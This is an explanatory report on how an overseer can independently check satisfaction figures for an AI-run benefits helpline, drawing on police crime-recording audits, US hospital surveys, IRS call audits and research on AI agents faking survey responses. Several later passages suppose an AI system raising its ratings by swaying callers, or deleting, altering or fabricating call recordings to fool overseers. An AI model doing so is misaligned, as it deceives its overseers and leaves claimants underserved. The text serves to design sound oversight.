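The 81% is probably too high. Auditors checked the separate computer systems that specialist units used for cases such as child abuse, and found that police had recorded only 500 of 912 crimes, or 55%. Some other reports left no computer record, so an audit of those records could not have found them. An inspector happened to be at a police station counter when a woman reported the theft of her phone, handbag and £40. The clerk refused to record a crime unless she could supply the phone's serial number, which the rules did not require.

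The audit's result matched the survey-based ratio for 2013–14 exactly. This was partly luck, because the two methods covered different crimes and five months of the audit period fell in the previous year, when the ratio was 71%. The agreement is still reassuring, because the methods shared almost no sources of error and both found a large shortfall.

### Repair, and the cost of honest recording

Several of HMIC's 13 recommendations would strengthen the force crime registrar, the person in each force who makes the final decision on whether something counts as a crime. In some forces senior officers had overruled registrars, and some registrars misunderstood the rules. HMIC wanted registrars trained, accredited and reporting directly to the deputy chief constable, outside the management of crime performance. It also wanted people independent of the investigation to decide whether to cancel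 crime records, and only the registrar to decide in rape cases. Barron had proposed going further and moving registrars out of the police chain of command to work for the elected commissioners who oversee forces, though those commissioners often wanted lower crime figures too.

Pushing staff to record more crime can lead to over-recording. When South Wales Police began recording crimes during the first call, it created records for events that turned out not to be crimes. It later cancelled up to 28% of the violence with injury offences recorded within a certain time of the call. The force spotted the problem by monitoring its cancellations and retrained the staff.

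From 2016 the inspectorate inspected forces' crime recording again in a rolling programme, and it later made these checks part of its regular inspections. By 2021–22 its estimate of the national recording rate had risen to about 92%. In December 2016, almost three years after the quality mark was withdrawn, Humpherson (2016), the head of statistics regulation, wrote to the ONS in *Assessment of Statistics on Crime in England and Wales* after reviewing its response to the requirements. The regulator reviewed police recording again in 2024 and found a marked improvement over the decade, but police-recorded crime still lacked the quality mark, by then renamed "accredited official statistics".

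Better recording also makes a police force look worse:

recorded crime = reported crime × recording rate

If reported crime stays the same and the recording rate rises from 81% to 92%, recorded crime goes up by about 14%. In 2013–14, improved recording hid most of a real fall in crime. The survey showed crime falling by 14%, while the recording ratio rose from 71% to 81%. Multiplying 0.86 by 81/71 gives 0.98, which matches the 2% fall in the police figures.

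Under-recording also distorts comparisons between forces. In HMIC's sample, West Midlands Police had recorded 328 of the 332 crimes that came in as incident reports, and Avon and Somerset had recorded 90 of 134. The samples are too small to rank forces, but if those rates were accurate and both areas had the same amount of reported crime, West Midlands would have recorded 47% more crime. Anyone who rewarded low figures would then have rewarded Avon and Somerset for leaving a third of its reported crimes unrecorded.

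One MP asked the police witnesses whether a commissioner who corrected the figures would be blamed for a crime wave. James Patrick thought the public would accept an honest explanation. Publishing an independently measured recording rate beside the count would make that explanation more convincing. The same would apply to a helpline whose score dropped after it started inviting every caller to rate it.

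### Waiting lists at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

A scandal in the United States the same year involved a similar weakness. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, aimed to give patients an appointment within 14 days of the date they requested, and managers' performance awards depended partly on waiting times. At its Phoenix hospital system, staff kept some veterans on paper or other unofficial lists. In May 2014 the department's inspector general reported on a sample of 226 patients there. The official data showed an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the true average was 115 days. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for care but did not appear on the official list.

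The department's own data could not show this because schedulers typed in the date from which the wait was measured. They could enter the next free appointment as the date the patient wanted, which produced a recorded wait of zero. Recalculating the average from these records would have given the same false result. Patients on an unofficial list had no recorded wait until someone booked them in. The problem came to light only after whistleblowers, including a retired Phoenix doctor, came forward and investigators compared the official list with paper printouts and patients' original requests for care. As in England and Wales, there had been earlier warnings. Congress's audit office had called the department's waiting-time data unreliable in 2012.

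### Where the comparison with satisfaction ends

Crimes and waits are events, so more than one source can provide evidence about them. A survey respondent can describe a burglary and say whether they phoned the police, and an auditor can listen to the call and apply a written rule to it. Memories are imperfect, but when the survey and the police records disagree, a third source can help decide which is right.

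A survey of opinions can't be checked against case files the way recorded crime can. In 2014 HMIC added questions to the Crime Survey and found that 66% of people trusted the police to record all the crimes they should. HMIC's audit of police files could test whether that trust was justified, but not whether 66% of people held it. Likewise, if an AI-run service's own survey finds that 77% of callers are satisfied and an independent survey finds 55%, the gap might come from selective invitations or from differences in wording, timing or interviewers.

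An overseer can still use the method for the factual parts of a survey. People can say whether they called, whether they got through, whether a payment arrived and whether they were invited to rate the service, and the overseer can compare each answer with a log or bank record. If many dissatisfied callers say they were never invited, the overseer can investigate that in the records.

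## Hospital patient surveys in the United States

American hospitals pay for the main survey of their patients but have little control over it. The Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS, pronounced "H-caps") has run nationally since 2006. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme for older people, writes the survey's questions and rules. Companies approved by CMS select the patients and collect their answers.

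Unlike the Crime Survey, which gathers its evidence without help from the police, HCAHPS depends on the hospitals because only they know who their patients were. An overseer surveying users of an AI-run helpline would similarly depend on the helpline to identify them. According to CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026), the scores published in April 2026 came from about 2.32 million completed surveys at 4,349 hospitals.

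### What a hospital can gain or lose

CMS publishes each hospital's scores, star ratings and response rate on a public website and updates them every quarter. Most general hospitals lose money if they don't take part. CMS also withholds 2% of hospitals' basic Medicare payments for inpatient care and redistributes the money according to performance (Johannes, 2026, *HCAHPS survey questions*). HCAHPS makes up a quarter of the performance score.

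A hospital with $100 million in these payments gives up $2 million, and its survey results determine how much of roughly $500,000 it gets back. A hospital that does well can get back more than it gave up. The money at stake is a small share of a hospital's income, but it gives the hospital good reason to care how patients answer.

### From the discharge list to the questionnaire

A hospital sends its list of discharged patients to its survey company, which CMS calls a vendor. The vendor removes anyone who is ineligible. Patients qualify if they were at least 18, stayed overnight, were not in hospital mainly for psychiatric care and were alive at discharge. CMS also excludes prisoners, people with a foreign address and those who went on to a hospice or nursing home, among others. These exclusions cause coverage error because they leave out some of the sickest patients, but CMS sets them for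 every hospital.

The vendor then draws a random sample. It must make the first contact between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge, so the woman will hear from it between 3 March and 12 April. If the hospital surveys by mail, the vendor sends her a questionnaire and, if she doesn't reply, a second one three weeks later. If the hospital surveys by phone, the vendor calls her up to five times, at different hours and on different days. The vendor stops collecting answers 49 days after the first attempt.

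The questionnaire has 32 questions, and neither the hospital nor the vendor may change their wording or order. The layout is also fixed, with answers listed vertically. The hospital can add up to 12 questions of its own, but only after the official ones, so they can't influence the official answers the way question order did in the Danish study of grant recipients.

CMS wants at least 300 completed surveys per hospital each year and tells vendors to aim for 335. If 17% of discharged patients are ineligible and 26% of the rest reply, the expected number of replies per discharge is:

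(1 − 0.17) × 0.26 = 0.216

The vendor therefore needs to sample 335 / 0.216, or about 1,550 discharges. With 300 replies, a score of 70% has a margin of sampling error of about 5 percentage points. A vendor that reaches 300 must still make every required attempt to reach everyone in the sample, which prevents it from stopping whenever the score looks good.

### The rules against coaching

Hospitals may put up posters about the survey and encourage patients to answer it, but they must not show patients the questionnaire before discharge, offer any incentive, or try to influence the answers. The letter sent with the questionnaire must not imply that the hospital hopes for a "10" or an "Always", or that its staff will benefit from one. CMS also requires vendors to withhold respondents' names from the staff who treat patients, which should reassure patients who expect to return to the same hospital.

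The separation is not complete. CMS prefers the letter to be on the hospital's letterhead, and a hospital administrator may sign it. Patients may trust a familiar name more than an unknown company's, but some could reasonably conclude that the hospital will read their answers.

### What the hospital still controls

The weakest point in the survey is the discharge list that the hospital gives the vendor. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 eligible patients, 700 of whom would give it the top rating. If it leaves 50 of the other 300 off the list, its score rises from 70% to 73.7% (700 / 950), even if the vendor samples perfectly from the list it receives.

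CMS trains vendors to look for sudden changes in hospitals' patient lists. In one of its examples, a list shrinks from 30 patients to 27 between two versions, and the vendor should investigate. A hospital that left out the same proportion of patients every month would not cause a sudden change. But hospitals bill someone for nearly every stay, so an investigator could compare the list with the bills.

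Hospitals have legitimate reasons to leave some patients out of surveys, but these omissions are still hard to check. CMS lets hospitals exclude patients who have asked for no publicity, and the health system studied in *Rurality and patients' hospital experience* did not survey people on a "do not survey" list. An overseer would want to know who can add names to such a list and whether patients who complained appear on it unusually often.

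The hospital also supplies patients' phone numbers and email addresses and decides how the vendor will contact them. It chooses the vendor and can switch to another at the start of a quarter, so vendors depend for their income on the hospitals they measure. Vendors also sell advice. One of them, Press Ganey, published *2026 Stars and Public Reporting* (2026), a briefing for hospitals that covers whether a hospital can predict how rule changes will affect its star rating. A vendor that gained a reputation for low scores might lose customers. CMS limits this risk by leaving vendors little discretion.

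### Adjusting the scores

Patients tend to give more favourable answers by phone than on paper, so a hospital could raise its raw score by choosing the phone. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) subtracts the average difference, a step it calls mode adjustment. It then makes a patient-mix adjustment, because some kinds of patient give higher ratings than others for the same care. For example, patients in poor health tend to give lower ratings, and those who planned their stay tend to give higher ones.

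For each characteristic *i*, let *a* be the adjustment, *h* the hospital's average and *m* the national average:

adjusted score = raw score + mode adjustment + sum of *aᵢ*(*hᵢ* − *mᵢ*)

The table applies this to two imaginary hospitals and the questions about communication with nurses. The phone adjustment comes from the table CMS introduced in January 2025, and the others come from CMS's *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026). Patients rate their health on a five-level scale, and each level worse than the national average adds 3.42 points. Each planned stay subtracts 4.78 points.

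| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Phone only | Mail only |
| Patients giving the most positive answer | 82% | 78% |
| Mode adjustment | −5.4 | 0 |
| Health 0.3 of a level worse than average | +1.0 | 0 |
| Planned stays 10 percentage points above average | −0.5 | 0 |
| Published score | 77% | 78% |

Hospital A looked four points better and ends up one point worse. Neither hospital did anything improper.

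The adjustments make hospitals comparable, but they don't show what patients really think. CMS uses mail as the reference because it needs one, and paper answers may have their own biases. Because patients rate their health after the stay, adjusting for health would also give a few points back to a hospital whose mistakes left people in worse health. An overseer would make a similar mistake by adjusting a helpline's ratings for callers' trust in it, because the helpline affects that trust.

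### The experiment behind the adjustments

Hospitals choose their own survey method, so a difference in scores between those that phone patients and those that write to them could come from the method or from the quality of care. *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients* (Elliott, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 CMS experiment that avoided this problem. The researchers sampled 36,001 patients from 46 hospitals and, within each hospital, randomly assigned each patient to one of six methods. A single organisation collected all the answers. Any consistent difference in scores between the six groups therefore came from the method.

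The table shows the response rates and the adjustments that CMS derived from the experiment. The adjustments in the last three rows are for patients with an email address.

| Method | Response rate | Adjustment for communication with nurses | Adjustment for overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 24.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Phone | 22.1% | −5.4 | −3.2 |
| Mail, then phone | 31.1% | −1.0 | +0.9 |
| Email, then mail | 30.6% | −1.5 | −0.3 |
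| Email, then phone | 30.3% | −2.2 | +1.1 |
| Email, then mail, then phone | 36.5% | −2.2 | +0.5 |

The effect of surveying by phone stands out, which fits the idea that people are more polite when talking to a person than when filling in a paper form. Elliott, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Updated Adjustment of the HCAHPS Survey for New Modes of Survey Administration*, describe most of the other effects as small and mixed in direction.

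Using several methods also reached people whom mail had missed. Combining all three methods brought in 32% more replies from white patients than mail alone, 75% more from Black patients and 90% more from Hispanic patients. Only 12.3% of maternity patients answered when surveyed by mail alone. The researchers also allowed an extra week for replies. People from racial and ethnic minorities made up 51% of those who answered in that week, compared with 40% of those who answered earlier. Late replies to patient surveys tend to describe worse experiences, so closing a survey early is likely to make patients' experiences look better than they were.

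The experiment overrepresented large hospitals. Of its 46 hospitals, 91% had at least 200 beds, compared with 28% of all hospitals in HCAHPS. The effects of survey mode also change over time. Before 2023, CMS subtracted 3.6 points from the nurse communication score of a hospital that used mail followed by phone, and it now subtracts 1.0, according to its *HCAHPS Survey Mode Adjustment*. If these effects can shift that much, an adjustment for an AI interviewer might need a new experiment after every major upgrade.

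### The changes of 2025 and the rules on AI

In January 2025, CMS introduced the three methods that start with an email. In the second quarter of 2024, 85% of hospitals used mail alone, according to CMS's *HCAHPS Update Training* (2025). A year later, 44% did, and 46% used one of the email methods. Hospitals then began supplying patients' email addresses as well. In the experiment, the share of patients with a known address ranged from 11% to 94% between hospitals, and patients without one missed the email stage. CMS adjusts for whether a patient has an address, but a hospital that collected addresses mainly from satisfied patients would still get more responses from them.

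CMS's *What's New* (2026) lists the other changes. CMS added eight questions and removed five, required the Spanish version for patients who prefer Spanish, and let relatives or friends answer for a patient. It limited hospitals to 12 questions of their own, where there had been no limit, and discontinued the automated phone survey, in which patients answered a recorded voice. According to NRC Health's *CAHPS Insider* (2025), the payment formula will use only the six unchanged parts of the survey until it switches to the new version.

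CMS has not issued a specific rule on AI interviewers. CMS's *Addendum to the HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026), which contains the year's changes to the survey manual, does not mention AI. But the existing rules would make AI interviewers hard to use. The January 2026 vendor application form (CMS, 2026) allows only the six methods in the table. Phone interviewers must read the script word for word, and vendors may use automatic dialing software only if a live interviewer then speaks to the patient. An AI that improvised follow-up questions, as Claude did in Anthropic's interviews, would break the script rule even if CMS counted it as an interviewer.

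HCAHPS also avoids most of the risks of using AI to sort comments, because the official questions have fixed answers. But patients can't use those questions to report a problem CMS didn't think of.

### Inspections and penalties

A CMS project team visits vendors, inspects their letters and scripts, and checks each quarter's data for unusual patterns, such as very high response rates or many unanswered questions. Vendors must monitor at least 10% of phone interviews and call attempts. They also send "seeded" letters and emails to their own staff, and to the project team on request, to check what patients receive. Seeding would suit an AI-run service well, because an overseer could place test callers among the real ones and see who is invited to take the survey.

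Vendors have to report their own errors, such as a programming fault that left eligible patients out of the sample. CMS can then footnote the hospital's published scores to warn of discrepancies in the vendor's data collection. If the problems persist, the hospital may lose part of its annual payment increase and face consequences under the incentive programme. The vendor may lose its approval, and could then no longer run the survey for any hospital. The threat of losing approval probably matters most, because 18 vendors handled 99.98% of the surveys in the second quarter of 2025.

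Outsiders can't easily judge how well CMS's inspections work, because CMS forbids vendors and hospitals from distributing the feedback. The public footnotes don't show how many violations the inspectors missed.

### The patients who don't answer

About 26% of eligible patients reply, and Elliott and colleagues note that response rates have been falling for years. At that rate, the worst-case bounds from the GOV.UK Chat example would be 74 percentage points apart. Random sampling prevents the hospital from choosing who gets a questionnaire, but it doesn't ensure that patients return the questionnaire.

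*Supplemental Items Reduce HCAHPS Response Rates* (Beckett, Hambarsoomian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment comparing a 59-question survey with the 32-question one. Fewer people answered the longer version, but the lower response rate did not change the scores. So a hospital whose response rate falls by a few points probably doesn't get a misleading score as a result. The finding covers only people who would answer a short survey but not a long one. Most patients answer neither, and the experiment can't show what they think.

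Nonresponse distorts hospitals' scores more than it distorts comparisons between hospitals. If unhappy patients are equally reluctant to reply at every hospital, every score is too high, but the ranking may still be roughly right. A single national helpline can't be ranked this way because it has no counterparts to compare it with.

### Chasing scores and rewarding the wrong care

Hospitals pay attention to their scores. Becker's Hospital Review's *Initial Findings from HCAHPS 2.0* used statistical models of 18,167 surveys to find which aspects of a stay best predict the overall rating, so that hospitals could set priorities. Such analysis isn't evidence of cheating. If it shows that patients value clear explanations, and nurses then explain more clearly, the survey has worked as intended. Focusing on scores becomes a problem if a hospital neglects something important because patients don't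 notice it.

Some critics argue that pursuing satisfaction can lead to harmful care. They feared that the survey's questions about pain encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids, and CMS removed those questions under a 2019 rule. Patients can also be pleased with treatment they didn't need. In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Fenton, Jerant and colleagues followed a national sample of American adults and found that those most satisfied with their doctors had higher medical costs and were more likely to die during the study. The researchers adjusted for differences in health, but people with serious illnesses that records don't capture may see their doctors more often and appreciate them more.

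The evidence for hospitals is more favourable. *Patients' Perception of Hospital Care in the United States* (Jha, Orav and colleagues, 2008) found that hospitals with higher HCAHPS scores also did somewhat better on measures of clinical care. The link was modest, so a good score can't replace checking the treatment itself. Medicare doesn't use it as a replacement, since three quarters of the incentive score comes from other measures.

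Defenders of HCAHPS can also point out that most of the survey isn't about satisfaction. NRC Health's *Updated HCAHPS Survey Dimensions* (2024) lists a question about how often staff kept the room and bathroom clean, and another about whether they explained which symptoms to watch for at home. Only two of the published measures, a rating from 0 to 10 and whether the patient would recommend the hospital, are overall judgments. A patient may give a 10 because the doctor was charming and still report that the doctor didn't explain side effects.

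Such questions can produce unflattering answers. According to CMS's *HCAHPS Survey Individual Question Top-Box Scores* (2026), only 49% of patients in the year to June 2025 chose the best answer to the question about side effects, compared with 88% for the question about information on symptoms after discharge. The two questions have different answer scales, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse hospitals are at explaining side effects. But unlike a rating of 7 out of 10, it gives hospitals a specific task to work on.

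Asking about events doesn't remove bias, though. CMS subtracts 6.1 points from phone answers about whether staff explained medicines, nearly twice as much as it subtracts from the overall rating. It subtracts only 0.9 points for cleanliness. Perhaps patients remember a dirty bathroom more easily than an unclear explanation, and are more likely to give a polite answer when their memory is vague. A helpline survey should therefore ask about events that callers can recall clearly, such as whether they had to phone again about the same problem.

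### What an AI-run service could copy

Most of the procedure would work for the disability helpline. A regulator could set the questions, approve a few survey companies and have them survey a random sample of callers after a fixed delay. It could ban incentives and coaching, test the survey methods in a randomised experiment, and fine the operator for leaving callers off the list.

The list of people to survey would be harder to protect for an AI-run service than for a hospital. A hospital stay has a clear beginning and end and leaves bills and medical notes, but a call that the system cut off after ten seconds may be recorded only in the system's own log. The overseer would need another source for the names of people who depend on the service, including those who never got through.

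The delay also protects hospital patients better than it would protect claimants who call the helpline, because patients who have gone home are usually no longer in contact with the hospital when the questionnaire arrives. A claimant may speak to the helpline several more times during the 49 days, and the operator can't stop those conversations without denying people help.

A deeper problem with the coaching rule is that it depends on intent. CMS bans communication "intended to influence survey results", which makes sense for a nurse who asks for a 10, but an AI system trained on ratings may find wording that raises them without anyone intending it. For example, it might end every call by asking whether it has explained everything clearly, without mentioning a survey, and callers who say yes may remember the call as clearer than it was. This would affect more patients than a similar habit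 in a nurse on one ward, because the same AI speaks to every caller.

A mode experiment would not detect this influence either. Suppose the AI raises satisfaction by 8 points among everyone who calls, and people also answer 5 points more favourably by phone than by mail. If satisfaction would be 55% without the AI's influence, the mail survey shows 63% and the phone survey 68%. The experiment correctly measures the 5-point difference, and adjusting for it brings both results to 63%. The 8 points remain because the AI influenced callers before the survey company contacted anyone.

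## How an oversight body can run an independent check

An overseer who copied the hospital survey would get a fair sample of callers but only one satisfaction figure. If that figure differed from the helpline's own, the overseer couldn't tell why. Surveying callers in three ways at once can show where the difference comes from, and payment records and recorded calls can show what no survey would.

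### Before the first questionnaire goes out

The overseer should first write the questions and a plan for analysing the answers, then lodge a dated copy with someone outside both organisations, such as the national statistics office. The plan has to specify who counts as a caller, how to treat "don't know" answers, and how large a gap would count as a problem. The completion rate on the NHS page varied between 38% and 55% depending on choices like these. If the overseer made them after seeing the results, the helpline's operator could fairly object that the overseer had picked the version it wanted.

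The operator should see an outline of the plan so that it can point out mistakes, but it probably shouldn't see the exact question wording, because the system could start repeating that wording in its calls.

The overseer then needs two sampling frames. One is the helpline's own list of callers. The overseer should ask for the whole list, covering a period that ended before the operator heard about the check, as the police inspectorate did with crime records. If the overseer asked for the phone numbers of 2,000 selected callers, the system would be able to give those callers better service.

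The other list has to come from a source other than the AI. The ministry that pays the benefit knows who receives it, and the phone company has a record of every call to the helpline, including those that lasted ten seconds. Both lists have gaps. Payment records leave out people who gave up before claiming, and phone records identify a line but not the person using it. A household survey could find people missing from both, but it would be expensive. If 4% of households contained someone who had tried to claim, the overseer would need replies from 31,250 households to find 1,250 such households. Adding a few questions to an existing survey would be cheaper. A survey the size of the Crime Survey for England and Wales, with 35,000 households a year, would find about 1,400.

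An outside company can do the fieldwork, as approved vendors do for American hospitals, but the overseer should choose and pay the company. The company must never tell the helpline whom it contacted or what those people answered. The overseer also collects facts about everyone in the sample from other records, such as whether the right payment arrived and when.

Finally, the overseer publishes all the results, including those that conflict, along with how many people were invited and how many replied. The operator can publish a response but shouldn't be able to edit or delay the report. In the audit of Social Security's phone figures, someone deleted the total waiting time from the draft after the agency had reviewed it.

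### Three groups and two gaps

Suppose the overseer draws two random groups from the helpline's list. The helpline surveys one and the outside company surveys the other. The company also surveys a random group from the outside list. Everyone gets the same questions, by the same method, the same number of days after their call.

| Group | Whose list | Who runs the survey | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
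| Service group | Helpline's | Helpline | 82% |
| Independent group | Helpline's | Outside company | 74% |
| Outside-list group | Outside body's | Outside company | 66% |

The service group and the independent group were split at random, so the 8-point gap between them estimates the effect of who runs the survey. That effect includes everything that changes when the helpline runs it, such as callers' politeness or fear, selective reminders and generous coding. The 8-point gap between the independent group and the outside-list group estimates the effect of which list is used. If the outside list covers the right people, the helpline's figure is 16 points too high.

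Simple arithmetic can test whether missing people really explain the gap between the lists. Assume that everyone on the helpline's list is also on the outside list. Let *u* be the share of the outside list that the helpline's list leaves out, and *x* the satisfaction rate among those people:

66 = (1 − *u*) × 74 + *u* × *x*

If 20% are missing, *x* is 34%, which is believable for people who could hardly get through. If only 10% are missing, *x* would have to be below zero, so the overseer would know that something else was contributing, such as out-of-date addresses on one of the lists.

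The comparison is valid only if the helpline doesn't know who is in the independent group. The helpline does need to know who is in its own group, but the overseer should hand over those names only when the questionnaires are due, so that the helpline has no time to treat those callers better.

People must also reply at similar rates in all the groups, and for similar reasons. Suppose 66% of people on both lists are satisfied, but satisfied people on the helpline's list are twice as likely to reply as dissatisfied ones, while on the outside list both are equally likely to reply. The group from the helpline's list would show 80% satisfaction and the group from the outside list 66%, so the overseer would wrongly attribute a 14-point difference to the choice of list. Equal response rates are reassuring but don't prove that the same kinds of people replied. The overseer can check this partly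 from records, for example by comparing what share of the respondents in each group had claims that failed.

### How many replies the comparison needs

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give formulas that reduce to the usual one for comparing two groups. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two satisfaction rates, the number of replies needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

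The 1.96 sets the usual 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. To distinguish 75% from 70%, the overseer needs 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 replies per group. The last column of the table assumes that 26% of people reply, as in the American hospital survey.

| Rates to distinguish | Replies per group | Invitations per group |
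|---|---|---|
| 82% and 74% | 420 | 1,600 |
| 75% and 70% | 1,250 | 4,800 |
| 75% and 72% | 3,400 | 13,000 |

With 1,250 replies in each group, both 8-point gaps in the example would have a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. At the 2.6% response rate that the IRS expected for its chatbot survey, each group would need about 48,000 invitations, and the overseer would still have good reason to doubt the results.

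Even the larger samples can't protect a small group of susceptible callers, who barely affect the average.

### Opinions the service has already changed

Let *o* be the satisfaction rate if the helpline had never influenced anyone's judgment, *m* the rise caused by that influence, *l* the effect of the list and *e* the effect of who runs the survey. If the effects simply add up, then:

service group = *o* + *m* + *l* + *e*

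independent group = *o* + *m* + *l*

outside-list group = *o* + *m*

Subtracting one line from another gives *e* or *l*, but *m* always cancels out, as it would in a mode experiment. To estimate *m*, the overseer needs people whom the helpline hasn't influenced.

The best opportunity comes before the system is running everywhere. The government can introduce it in a random half of areas and make the rest wait six months. The effect is then the change in the areas that have the system minus the change in the areas still waiting. In this invented example, the waiting areas keep their human call centres:

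| | Areas with the AI | Waiting areas | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 60% to 70% | 60% to 62% | +8 points |
| Paid correctly | 80% to 78% | 80% to 81% | −3 points |

The payments suggest that callers became happier while getting less of what they were owed, so the overseer has a reason to examine the calls that led to the wrong payments. Satisfaction alone would make the system look like a success.

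A staggered introduction needs many areas as well as many people, because callers in the same area share a local office and a local economy. Statisticians divide the number of replies by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

Here *k* is the number of replies per area and *ρ* is the share of the variation in satisfaction that comes from differences between areas. With 125 replies from each of ten areas and a *ρ* of 0.02, the design effect is 3.5, so the 1,250 replies give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 360. Spreading them over fifty areas, with 25 replies each, would raise that to about 840. Once every area has the system, no comparison group remains, so the operator should also stagger major updates.

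If the system is already running everywhere, or officials chose where it started, the overseer needs a comparison area, such as a neighbouring region that still uses human staff. This is weaker evidence because it assumes that satisfaction in both places would have changed by the same amount without the system. Officials may well start with areas that are already improving, in which case the assumption may not hold. Several years of earlier figures can show whether satisfaction had been changing by similar amounts in both places.

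People who have stopped claiming are also worth surveying, because they have less to fear and no longer talk to the helpline. But someone who stopped because they found a job will remember the helpline differently from someone who lost an appeal, so the overseer should compare former claimants with current claimants whose claims went similarly.

Complaints and appeals can reveal errors that satisfied callers don't know about, but their number is hard to interpret. If appeals fall by a third, the helpline may be making better decisions or discouraging people from appealing. The overseer can check by reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If many of them were wrong, better decisions probably don't explain the fall.

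### Listening to 200 tax calls

An auditor can also skip the survey and judge the service directly. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recorded calls between taxpayers and IRS employees and judged that 52 callers, or 26%, did not receive quality service. The same method would suit an AI helpline at least as well.

The calls came from five phone lines between 15 February and 15 May 2025. TIGTA drew 100 at random from two lines about unpaid tax and underreported income, and 100 from three lines about accounts, identity theft and cases with the Taxpayer Advocate. It had planned for a margin of error of 6 points, expecting about 10% of calls to fail. On the first two lines, 18% of calls failed, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 37%. On the other three, 34% failed, with an interval of 21% to 48%.

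The 26% is the failure rate in the sample. The lines with the higher failure rate handled more calls, so the estimate for all 3.76 million recordings is 28%, or about 1.05 million calls. Weighting each of the five lines by its size also gives 28%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. TIGTA describes these calls as a million taxpayers, though someone who called twice would be counted twice.

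The faults are mostly ones that a satisfaction survey would handle badly. In 22 calls the line dropped, the employee hung up or a promised transfer never happened, and a survey at the end of the call might never reach those people. Fourteen callers got inaccurate information, which they may not have realised. Another 20 had long holds. Only seven calls were discourteous, and courtesy is the thing callers can judge most easily. (Some calls had more than one fault.)

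This kind of audit depends on the recordings being available and complete. The IRS keeps them for 60 days, so an auditor who asks in June can't hear a call from March. A system error also left out about 41,000 recordings over three days, and TIGTA was already reviewing its sample when the error was discovered. The missing recordings made up 1% of the total, so even if every one of those calls had gone badly, the 28% would rise by less than a percentage point.

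Deliberate gaps would matter far more. If a service deleted the recordings of half its failed calls, a true failure rate of 28% would look like 16%. An AI system that stores its own recordings might also be able to alter them or fabricate a convincing recording of a call that never happened.

The overseer can compare the recordings with the phone company's log of when each call began and ended. It can also require the service to send a hash of each recording as soon as the call finishes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The hash can reveal later changes to a recording, but not whether the recording was false from the start. Test callers who keep their own copies would help catch false recordings.

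### Fake and careless respondents

The independent survey could itself contain false answers. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completes online surveys while posing as a consistent human respondent. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), it evaded nearly all existing detection methods. Adding between 10 and 52 fake responses to the major national polls before the 2024 US election would have flipped the predicted winner.

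That race was very close, so a few answers could reverse the lead. A satisfaction rate is harder to shift. Adding 52 fake "satisfied" answers to 1,250 real ones would raise a 66% rate to 67%.

Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also argue that nobody can check Westwood's results while the code is secret. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected their reply. One of them works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

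Estimates of the share of survey respondents that are AI vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, and 1% or less on every other platform. Prolific funded the study and built its detector, and Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that outsiders can't verify the results because they have no access to the detector. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants failed AI tests, depending on the platform. The same tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of people the researchers had met in person. Correcting for that error rate gives roughly 4% to 40%. The two studies used different tests and platforms,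 so neither result rules out the other, and both could soon be out of date.

All these figures come from opt-in surveys, which anyone can join. The overseer can instead survey people chosen at random. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Pew picks home addresses at random, makes contact by post and lets nobody enrol themselves. Someone on Pew's panel who had an AI answer for them could earn about $22 a month, whereas a person running several fake accounts on opt-in panels might in theory make $30,000. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) also recommends random samples, with a personal code to enter the survey, though NORC runs a panel of this kind and so has an interest in recommending them.

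Mailed invitations with single-use codes would keep most fraudsters out of a helpline survey too. But Pew's argument is about people who cheat for small payments, and an operator whose contract depends on the score would have much more to gain. The codes should therefore never pass through the helpline, and the survey company should phone a few randomly chosen respondents to confirm that they replied.

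People chosen at random can still decline to answer. One of Pew's 2026 surveys had a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it (Pew Research Center, 2026). Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random recruitment is no longer enough to make a survey trustworthy. They work for a firm that sells both random and non-random samples, but they are right that the recruitment method alone doesn't settle whether a survey can be trusted.

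Making respondents prove who they are can raise the share of bogus answers in a survey. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested this on 11,114 people in an opt-in survey, 10% of whom claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Before any screening, 7% had answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, which hardly anyone would do honestly. When Mercer kept only the people whose names and addresses matched a voter file, that share rose to 12%. Half of the sample had refused to give those details, and most of those who refused were genuine respondents. In a helpline survey, the cautious people removed by this check could include many of the critics, while the remaining people who say yes to everything would raise the satisfaction score.

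Screening written comments for AI-written text is no better. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points out that existing detectors are meant for long texts, not the short fragments people type into surveys. A disabled claimant may also have a good reason to let an AI write down their complaint.
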